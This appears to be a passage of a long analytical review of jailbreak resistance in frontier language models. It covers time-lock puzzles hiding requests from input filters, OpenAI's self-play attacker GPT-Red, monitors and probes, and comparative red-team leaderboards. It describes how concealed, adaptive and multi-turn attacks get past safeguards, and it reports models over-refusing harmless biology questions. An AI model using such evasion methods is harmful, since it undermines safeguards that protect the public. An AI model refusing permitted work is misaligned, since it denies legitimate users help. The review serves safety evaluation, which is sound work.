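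Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By Euler's theorem, this exponent can be replaced by its remainder on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the puzzle's creator still gets the answer quickly, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

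In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out, but the filter does not have time to solve it and so cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The filter must either let the prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

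The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to conceal a message, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- The model looks for concealed puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds.

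The last assumption is the most artificial. Ball and colleagues construct such a model to prove that one can exist. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that strange-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing the theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. Their argument is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it does not show that Claude or any other existing model has this weakness.

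The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the proof. The theorem rules out a general method for building input filters that use little compute and work for every possible model. It leaves open whether a particular filter can protect a particular model. The practical evidence of holes in current filters comes from successful attacks, most of which used methods far simpler than a time-lock puzzle.

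The assumption about computing power does not always hold either. Anthropic's 2025 prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the filter was about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues regard this as impractical, since a developer with a trustworthy filter that strong could use it in place of the model. But judging whether a reply is harmful is a narrower task than answering every question, and a developer might trust a model only with the narrower task. The stronger objection is that such large classifiers are expensive, which is why Anthropic moved to smaller ones.

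Checking the model's output avoids much of the difficulty of detecting disguised requests, because the reply still has to contain the restricted help, and a classifier can detect that help if it is in plain language. An attacker can ask for a coded reply, but the developer can block text that its classifiers cannot decode, though this also blocks some harmless replies.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters that holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It concerns replies whose harm is hard to detect, such as a business plan that subtly disadvantages certain clients. They acknowledge that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Weapon-making instructions are usually closer to that easy case, though dual-use advice can be hard to judge even when the wording is clear.

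The theorem about input filters does not cover probes, because probes read the model's internal state. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without such access cannot guarantee safety. A model that decodes a concealed request must represent the result somewhere in its computation, so a probe could in principle detect the request without decoding it again. The proof relies on the filter having less computing power than the model, and a probe removes that gap by using the model's own computation.

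A probe may still fail to recognise what the model has decoded. Anthropic argues that a model's internal state is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. Research on open models only partly supports this. Some jailbreaks left the internal sign of harm intact, but one suffix sharply lowered a small model's refusal score. An input that also hid the harm from the probe would get past the first stage of Anthropic's cascade, and the stronger classifier would never check the exchange.

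## GPT-6 Astra: training the model itself to resist

Filters don't change the model itself, so an attacker who gets past them faces only the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI strengthened those refusals in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on September 3, 2026. Two days before the release, OpenAI said it had improved the safeguards around the previous generation, GPT-5.6, and had since invested further in the model itself.

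OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, with no outer safeguards running. Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. The two figures are hard to compare because the prompts came from attackers trying to beat earlier models.

### An attacker that learns from the defender

Adversarial training needs a large and varied supply of attacks, more than people can write. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's solution, a language model that learns to attack other language models. This model performs the inner maximization in the min-max formula, replacing gradient search. Training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, and the researchers call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

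The method is *self-play*, in which the attacker and a group of defender models train at the same time:

1. The training software picks a task, such as a web search on behalf of a user, and one of the defenders to carry it out. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and one place to write, such as a single search result.
2. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
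3. Automated checks reject any attack that relies on access a real attacker would not have. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
5. The training algorithm adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, and the loop starts again.

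As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones, which give the defenders harder practice. Facing several defenders keeps the attacker from relying on the quirks of one. Defenders must also finish the task to earn their reward, because otherwise they could learn to resist every attack by doing nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the attacker GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. An early version of GPT-Red also found attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, a weakness that Ye and colleagues attribute to role confusion. These attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained using GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI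 keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that outsiders cannot use its capabilities.

All of this concerns prompt injection, and the protection does not seem to have carried over to jailbreaks. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but the same model refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. The two tests are not matched, and GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on GPT-Red's injections, but the gap is too large to ignore. Wallace and colleagues count jailbreaks among the attacks they study, but they describe GPT-Red as an agent trained to find prompt injections.

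For Astra, OpenAI extended adversarial training to jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity. The system card indicates that attacker models wrote at least some of the training data. It says that GPT-Red supplied some test prompts and was the basis of Astra's prompt-injection training, but does not say whether GPT-Red wrote the jailbreaks Astra trained on. The method was probably similar, with Astra rewarded for refusing restricted requests.

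### The static test

OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts when instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused without production safeguards. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models from the same family as Astra.

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's minimum on the held-out half |
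|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Moderate violence | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Half the prompts in each category came from a *held-out* attacker, a model that had written none of the training data. An attacker model tends to reuse certain tricks, and a defender can learn to spot those without becoming more resistant to others. A test that used only attackers from training could not distinguish this from a broader improvement in resistance.

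OpenAI published only the combined scores, but they are enough to calculate the minimum in the last column. Astra failed on 2.7% of all the high-risk biology prompts. Even if every failure came from the held-out half, the failure rate there would be

2 × 2.7% = 5.4%,

so Astra must have refused at least 94.6% of the prompts from the unfamiliar attacker. It cannot simply have memorised the habits of the attackers it trained against. The cybersecurity result is less reassuring, since the refusal rate on the held-out half could be as low as 83%. The held-out attacker may also resemble the others, because it had the same instructions and the same earlier models to beat.

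Cybersecurity is also Astra's weakest category overall, with about one prompt in twelve getting through. Failure could matter most here, because Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity.

The cheaper models matter too, because an attacker can choose which model to ask. GPT-6 Sol failed on 14.2% of the high-risk biology prompts, about five times Astra's rate, but scored 50.6% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, not far below Astra's 55.8%. Someone refused by Astra could take the same request to GPT-6 Sol and lose little expertise, although GPT-6 Sol also has outer safeguards.

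### How choosing the prompts affects the scores

OpenAI cautions that testing with prompts chosen because they succeeded against earlier models makes those models look worse than they would in real traffic. This selection can also make a new model look better than it is.

Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 prompts and an old model refuses 95% of them. A developer builds a test from the 500 that worked, so the old model scores 0%. Now suppose a new model is equally robust but fails on a different, random 5% of prompts. It will refuse about 475 of the 500, raising the score from 0% to about 95% without any improvement in robustness.

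Some of Astra's gain probably reflects real improvement, because a prompt that beats one OpenAI model evidently has a good chance of beating another. GPT-6 Luna, which is newer than the models the attackers were trying to beat, still failed on about a quarter of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra resisted nearly all of them.

OpenAI's broader test of biology refusals, which draws partly on user traffic, supports this. The score for safe responses to severe requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, and the score for dual-use requests rose from 0.911 to 0.970. But Astra also wrongly refused more harmless biology requests, about 2.2% compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

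### Twenty-five attempts

OpenAI ran a second test because fixed prompts cannot react to a refusal as a person can. In this test, attackers converse with the model over several turns and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI derived these attackers from internal red-teaming exercises and says they were quite different from the ones it used in training. The grade depends on whether a reply could meaningfully help someone cause harm.

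The worst-case score counts a model as robust to n attempts only if it withstands all n. Astra did better on this score than earlier models. This is stronger evidence than the static result because the attackers were responding to Astra itself, so the improvement could not have come from the choice of old prompts.

The static scores also look less comfortable once an attacker can try repeatedly. If Astra refuses each attempt with probability 97.3% and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all 25 is

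0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50.

An attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one answer. At Astra's cybersecurity score of 91.5%, the attacker would need only eight attempts for about the same odds.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are easier to unlock than others. Suppose Astra never fails on nine-tenths of restricted requests, but fails 27% of the time on the remaining tenth. Its average failure rate is still 2.7%. For a request picked at random, the chance that it withstands 25 attempts is now

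0.9 + 0.1 × 0.73²⁵ ≈ 0.90.

Most requests would be completely safe, but attacks on the vulnerable tenth would almost always succeed. The simple formula would overstate the risk for the first group and far understate it for the second. The average should not reassure the developer, because an attacker may want something from the second group.

Attackers also learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker model making separate attempts with the same model seeing the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the gap grew as the number of queries increased. Its task was to make another model break a developer's instructions, not to obtain weapon knowledge, but a jailbreaker can refine an attack in the same way. Once an attack works, the jailbreaker may be able to reuse it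 on the next question without repeating the failed attempts.

None of these calculations includes the outer safeguards. In normal use, an attempt also has to get past the monitors, and a blocked attempt can draw attention to the account. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's biology safeguards between May and August 2025, which OpenAI worked to fix during the testing. By the end, universal attacks on the full system still existed, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who set off that many flags would probably have lost the account before finishing the attack.

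### The monitors around Astra

Astra's first outer safeguard is a fast topic check that passes conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower model, the safety reasoner. The check uses two kinds of classifier, and either can pass a conversation on. One reads Astra's activations, and the other is an updated version of the classifiers used with earlier models. The safety reasoner then classifies the reply using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

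This differs from Anthropic's cascade, where the first stage already estimates harm. To get past OpenAI's first check, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology at all, which is probably harder than making a biology question look innocent. However, the system is more expensive to run because the reasoner also has to examine many honest biology questions.

The activation probes that can pause a reply midway are a separate safeguard, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Terra. A paused reply resumes if a further check finds it harmless; otherwise it ends. OpenAI uses the probes for higher-risk cases. It has to train new ones for each model because the same content produces different activations in different models.

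OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for higher-risk users. When it is on, the model itself may refuse dual-use questions that it would answer for most people.

There is less public evidence about the monitors than about the refusals. OpenAI says the reasoner performed comparably to GPT-5.5 in offline tests. It also published a small comparison in which the system blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra, and 85% in the ordinary configuration. If those figures are typical, the monitors miss roughly one case in seven, and the model has to refuse the rest.

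Monitors also protect only the conversations that pass through them. In 2025 the UK institute found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the faults. A better classifier would not have helped, because the text never reached it.

### What the testers found

OpenAI's own red team attacked the model and its safeguards together. One measured part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a thousand Nvidia A100 chips for about eight days. OpenAI notes that this figure covers running Astra but not the attacker models, and that the testers, unlike outsiders, could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal policies.

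The searches found new jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and continues to test them. Known jailbreaks did not work materially better than before. The total GPU-hours show that OpenAI made a serious effort, but they are a poor measure of how hard the next jailbreak will be to find. The number of successful attacks and the work each one took would be better measures.

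Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks, using both people and automated tools. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock enough of what the policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much it damaged the model's abilities (the jailbreak tax). An attack that unlocked one narrow behaviour, or that carried a heavy jailbreak tax, might therefore not have counted. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many hours they spent, so their result is hard to compare with Anthropic's result after 1,736 hours.

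SecureBio provided the clearest outside measurement, using its BioTIER test on Astra with safeguards running:

| BioTIER result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through 17.1% of the designated requests, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.8%. But it refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Harmless biology questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones in practice, so these added refusals mostly affect students and researchers. OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants, although its announcement was mainly about cybersecurity.

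Astra refused 97.3% of jailbreaks without outer safeguards but only 82.9% of SecureBio's requests with them. The two tests measure different things. OpenAI used requests for help that its own policy forbids, while SecureBio decided for itself which requests a model should refuse, so part of the gap is probably a disagreement about what to refuse. SecureBio's test, BioTIER, contains 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates, in three tiers that range from topics that could contribute to a catastrophe to ordinary biology. It mainly tests whether a model recognises a dangerous question, and is a much weaker test of whether the model withstands someone who disguises one.

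A model's score may also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. Such changes make small differences between models hard to interpret, but the 17-point rise in Astra's refusals is large enough to take seriously.

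### How much of the evidence is OpenAI's own

Most of the evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks comes from OpenAI, which trained the model, built or chose the attackers, set the standard for success and published the results. SecureBio's measurement is independent, but it covers refusals more than jailbreaks. The four red teams were outsiders, but the public knows their findings only through OpenAI's summary. OpenAI had good reason to look hard for weaknesses, since it has to deal with the consequences of missing them, but outsiders may think of attacks that it did not think to test.

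Prompt injection results allow a rough comparison of internal and outside scores. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested Astra with safeguards on and estimated an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like OpenAI, Gray Swan found an improvement, but its estimated failure rate for Astra was noticeably higher. Gray Swan used different attacks, so the difference does not show that OpenAI's score is wrong.

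*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks broke many defences that had looked strong against fixed ones, so static results warrant caution. OpenAI's multi-turn test partly addresses this concern, because its attackers adapted to Astra and had no role in its training. A more convincing test would give outside experts time to design attacks specifically against Astra and would publish how many attempts they needed. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that Astra resists the attacks OpenAI has tried much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but it does not support treating 97.3% as the chance that Astra would refuse a determined attacker.

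Even a real improvement may be lost in the next round of training, as happened with the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that rarely refused SecureBio's DNA-screening requests. SecureBio found that the variant sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. That lowers the immediate risk, but a user could still apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6, eleven days before OpenAI released the model.

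## The FAR.AI leaderboard: comparing developers by the cost of a jailbreak

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which doesn't help anyone choose between companies. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same jailbreaks against flagship models from four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a working jailbreak for each model.

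### Requests, combinations and the 75% rule

FAR.AI used 360 restricted requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical information that has little legitimate use but never mention a harmful purpose. The other half are less technical, but their harmful purpose is obvious. A language model drafted the requests, and two outside specialists reviewed each of the technical ones. The specialists disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, probably because those fields overlap more with ordinary industry.

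All four models nearly always refused when FAR.AI asked directly. Given ten chances at each request, Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Without jailbreaks, there was little difference between the companies.

To build the jailbreaks, FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500 more based on what had worked before, without tailoring them to any of the four models.

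Testing every combination on every request and every model would have taken more than two million prompts, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If the combination succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on over 75% of the requests in at least one domain, so even a jailbreak that works only for explosives would count as universal.

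### What the grader missed

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful details. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. This is much stricter than counting every reply that isn't a refusal, but the grader did not check whether the details were correct, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker. Timm and colleagues respond that the jailbreak tax shrinks in stronger models, as Zhu and colleagues found.

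FAR.AI's red-teamers also labelled 600 replies by hand. The grader had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures as successes, but it had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. These misses can stop an effective technique from counting as universal under the 75% rule. If a technique gets real help on all 72 biology requests but the grader misses a third of the replies, the technique scores about 48 out of 72, or 67%.

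The biology miss rate comes from only 60 replies, and the grader may do better on the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3, so the bar could be reached. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed 11%.

The grader's misses probably don't explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's good results. The hand-labelled sample included 100 replies from each of two earlier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and after a second review the labellers found no successful jailbreaks among them.

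### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists | 0 |

The expert's combinations were far more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, the share rose from 6.3% to 77%, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from 1.8% to 46%. Gemini looked 3.5 times as robust as Grok under random search, but less than twice as robust against someone who knew what usually works.

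Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini, and the technical report says that even expert guidance did not produce one for Grok 4.5. By contrast, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested.

Biology is also the only domain where all four companies block many requests before the model writes anything. Google's system stopped at least 97% of the undisguised biology requests this way, but under 3% of those in any other domain. Anthropic's system stopped all the undisguised requests in every domain. These filters probably explain much of the pattern, but not all of it. OpenAI's system blocked fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests at this stage, yet GPT-5.6 Sol yielded no universal chemistry jailbreak, so later layers such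 as its trained refusals must have stopped the attacks.

### What zero in a thousand means

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in 1,000 tries. An attacker who picked combinations the same way would need on average

1,000 / 63 ≈ 16 tries

to find the first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure is 1,000 / 18, or about 56.

Finding none in 1,000 does not mean that none exist. If a share p of all the combinations work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

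(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

The true rate for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, by the statistical rule of three (3 divided by the number of tries). At that rate an attacker would need about 330 tries on average, roughly twenty times as many as for Grok. But there could still be as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of the 100 million combinations.

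### From tries to dollars

FAR.AI calculated each headline price by dividing its spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At those prices, it would have spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini, or roughly $4 and $5 per combination. This money paid the companies' charges for using the models. An attacker would also need FAR.AI's tools or similar ones, and might lose accounts to bans.

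An average can make a model look weaker than it is if most of the jailbreaks are minor variations on one idea. Ten near-copies are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated weaknesses scattered through the pool. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which multiplies four things:

cost = price per prompt × prompts per combination × combinations per success × correction for near-copies

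They assume a thrifty attacker who tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails more than half. Survivors get 103 prompts in all, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. Suppose a prompt costs five cents, one combination in ten survives the first test, and one in 16 is universal. The attacker then sends on average

8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 prompts per combination,

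and spends 17.5 × 16 × $0.05 = $14. Without the quick first test the bill would be about $82. If the successes overlap so heavily that they are worth only half their number, both figures double.

On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 in chemistry and $206 in cyber, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581, leaving out biology. The order of the companies stayed the same whenever Timm and colleagues changed their assumptions, but the order of the domains depends on the estimate. By simple average, cyber was Grok's cheapest domain at $24, but on this estimate it is the most expensive of the four in which random search found anything.

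The figure of over $14,000 for the two strongest models deserves more caution. It is a statistical bound based on the same reasoning as the 0.3% and describes average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay far less. It works out to roughly $42 a try over about 330 tries, more than eight times what FAR.AI spent per combination on Gemini. The bound is also identical for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't reflect what each company charges. FAR.AI says the cost of a jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between companies. Measured in tries, which are easier to interpret, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least twentyfold.

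### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks. The techniques in its pool can include a second message, but that message doesn't depend on the model's reply. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive attacks need many queries against each target, which would have been far too expensive across 1,500 combinations.

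The most important limit on the good results is that they come from fixed combinations of jailbreak techniques. The UK AI Security Institute succeeded against Anthropic's deployed classifiers with an automated, adaptive attack. FAR.AI's *Model evaluation* page describes a similar result from its own 2025 experiment, in which layered defences stopped every conventional attack but failed against a more elaborate one 71% of the time. Zero successes with fixed combinations show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist what a person could assemble from public sources, but they are little evidence of how the models would hold up against a patient expert.

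### Hours of expert effort

The UK institute measures robustness by the time its own experts, who adapt their attacks to the target, need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the first, using an attack that was already public, and over seven hours to jailbreak the second.

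The time also depended on what the experts asked for. On one model, they needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other harmful content. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment by companies, since more capable models were only slightly more robust. In a public attack competition, differences in models' scores on a test of graduate-level science accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). FAR.AI's results fit this, because the four models it tested were all flagships but still fell into two groups with very different robustness.

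Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". Seven hours for people who have broken models for two years might be months for a beginner, and the same team gets faster as it builds better tools. At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000. Davies was describing a 2025 model, so the two figures don't conflict, but the comparison shows why $14,000 should not be read as the least a skilled attacker would have to spend.

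### Longer conversations and other models

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal biology jailbreak, because Cisco's researchers steered each conversation as it went and needed only some restricted information from it, whereas FAR.AI required one fixed technique to work on more than three-quarters of a long list.

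The 88% success rate in Constantin's headline is probably not a rate for biological weapons. It matches the highest figure in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May that tested 15 closed models on many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and profanity.

The May report is more useful for showing how the ranking changes with the type of test. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on single prompts, at 2.19%, but its rate rose to 11.16% when attacks were spread over several turns, above the 7.89% for Amazon's small Nova 2 Lite. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, while the rate for another Amazon model, Nova Lite, fell by about 35 percentage points. Settings also affected the results, and turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 points. Conley and Chang tested the models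 without the filters that finished products add, so their figures don't describe what ordinary users would encounter.

Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC, in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, that the AI security testing company Mindgard had jailbroken two models outside FAR.AI's four in July. Both models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, come from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak worked, the models would discuss any topic and even suggest other harmful ones. Moonshot began an internal review, said it welcomed outside input and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. The article shows that the models could fail badly, but it gives no success rate or measure of effort that would allow a comparison with other models.

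### Why the rankings differ

| Tester | Attack | What counts as a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Fixed combinations | One technique works on over 75% of a domain's requests | 0 to 63 per 1,000 random tries |
| Davies | Experts who adapt | One technique consistently gets accurate harmful help | 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
| Conley and Chang | Conversations that adapt | One attack succeeds | 7.89% to 88.30% of attacks |

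The definition of a universal jailbreak can by itself reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each face 1,000 techniques. On model A, one technique works on 80% of requests and the others never work. On model B, every technique works on 40% of requests. Under FAR.AI's rule, A would have one universal jailbreak and B none, so B would look safer. But an attacker who picked a technique at random would succeed 40% of the time on B and less than 0.1% of the time on A. The hand-labelled replies suggest that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI are not like B, but a count of universal jailbreaks can't rule out that they are.

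The ranking depends on the attacker's budget, because a weak attacker finds only the easiest weaknesses. It also depends on which safeguards are running and where the prompts came from. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of FAR.AI's combinations, but when OpenAI tested it without outer safeguards, it refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks.

All four companies have released newer models since July, and other testers have measured some of them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI's test instead measures the chance that one technique unlocks most of a domain, which is a far worse failure. Gemini's rate of about one in 18 is therefore not equivalent to Grok 4.5's one in 16 on FAR.AI's test, although the numbers are close.

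The security company F5 ranks Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with 93.31 points to Claude Opus 5's 93.05, a gap too small to mean much. In FAR.AI's test, however, Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break. The newer version or the different test could explain Grok's better result in F5's index.

None of FAR.AI's figures account for false positives. These are a practical concern with Claude, which, according to Constantin, blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, so it would penalise such refusals.

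### The weakest provider

FAR.AI argues that a determined attacker will try another model if one refuses, so the security of the whole field depends largely on the weakest models that people can reach. If every model gave equally good help, the attacker would need to pay only the lowest price on the list, which is $58 using FAR.AI's averages. Raising the cost of breaking Claude to a million dollars would not change that. Fixing Grok would raise the lowest price to $278, and fixing Gemini as well would raise it to over $14,000.

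The weak point is the assumption that the models give equally good help. An attacker who moves to a less capable model gets worse answers, so safeguards on the most capable model still limit access to help that only it can give. Switching also takes effort, and each failed attempt gives a developer a chance to notice. FAR.AI acknowledges that some attackers may give up or attract attention first. However, a company that bans a user can't directly stop that user from opening an account with a competitor.

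The argument is also weaker for biology than for chemistry, explosives and cyber. In those three areas, FAR.AI's random search found a cheap jailbreak for two of the four models. It found none in biology, so its results provide little evidence that someone trying to make a bioweapon could simply switch from Claude to Grok.

A bigger problem is that the leaderboard covers only four models and omits those with the weakest safeguards. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded 98–100% of the time. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model complied with 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% when attacked. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK and US government institutes found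 that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without any persuasion.

If those models are good enough for an attacker's purpose, fixing Grok and Gemini changes little. The main counterargument, given in the title of The Decoder's article, is that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. But that lead may not last. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap* cites an estimate that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse, points out that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it, which nobody can do with copies that people have downloaded and can retrain.

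The weakest-provider argument therefore supports bringing poorly defended closed models up to the level of the best, which FAR.AI's results suggest is possible. But it gives little reason to expect that doing so would stop attackers from getting help altogether.

### A minimum standard

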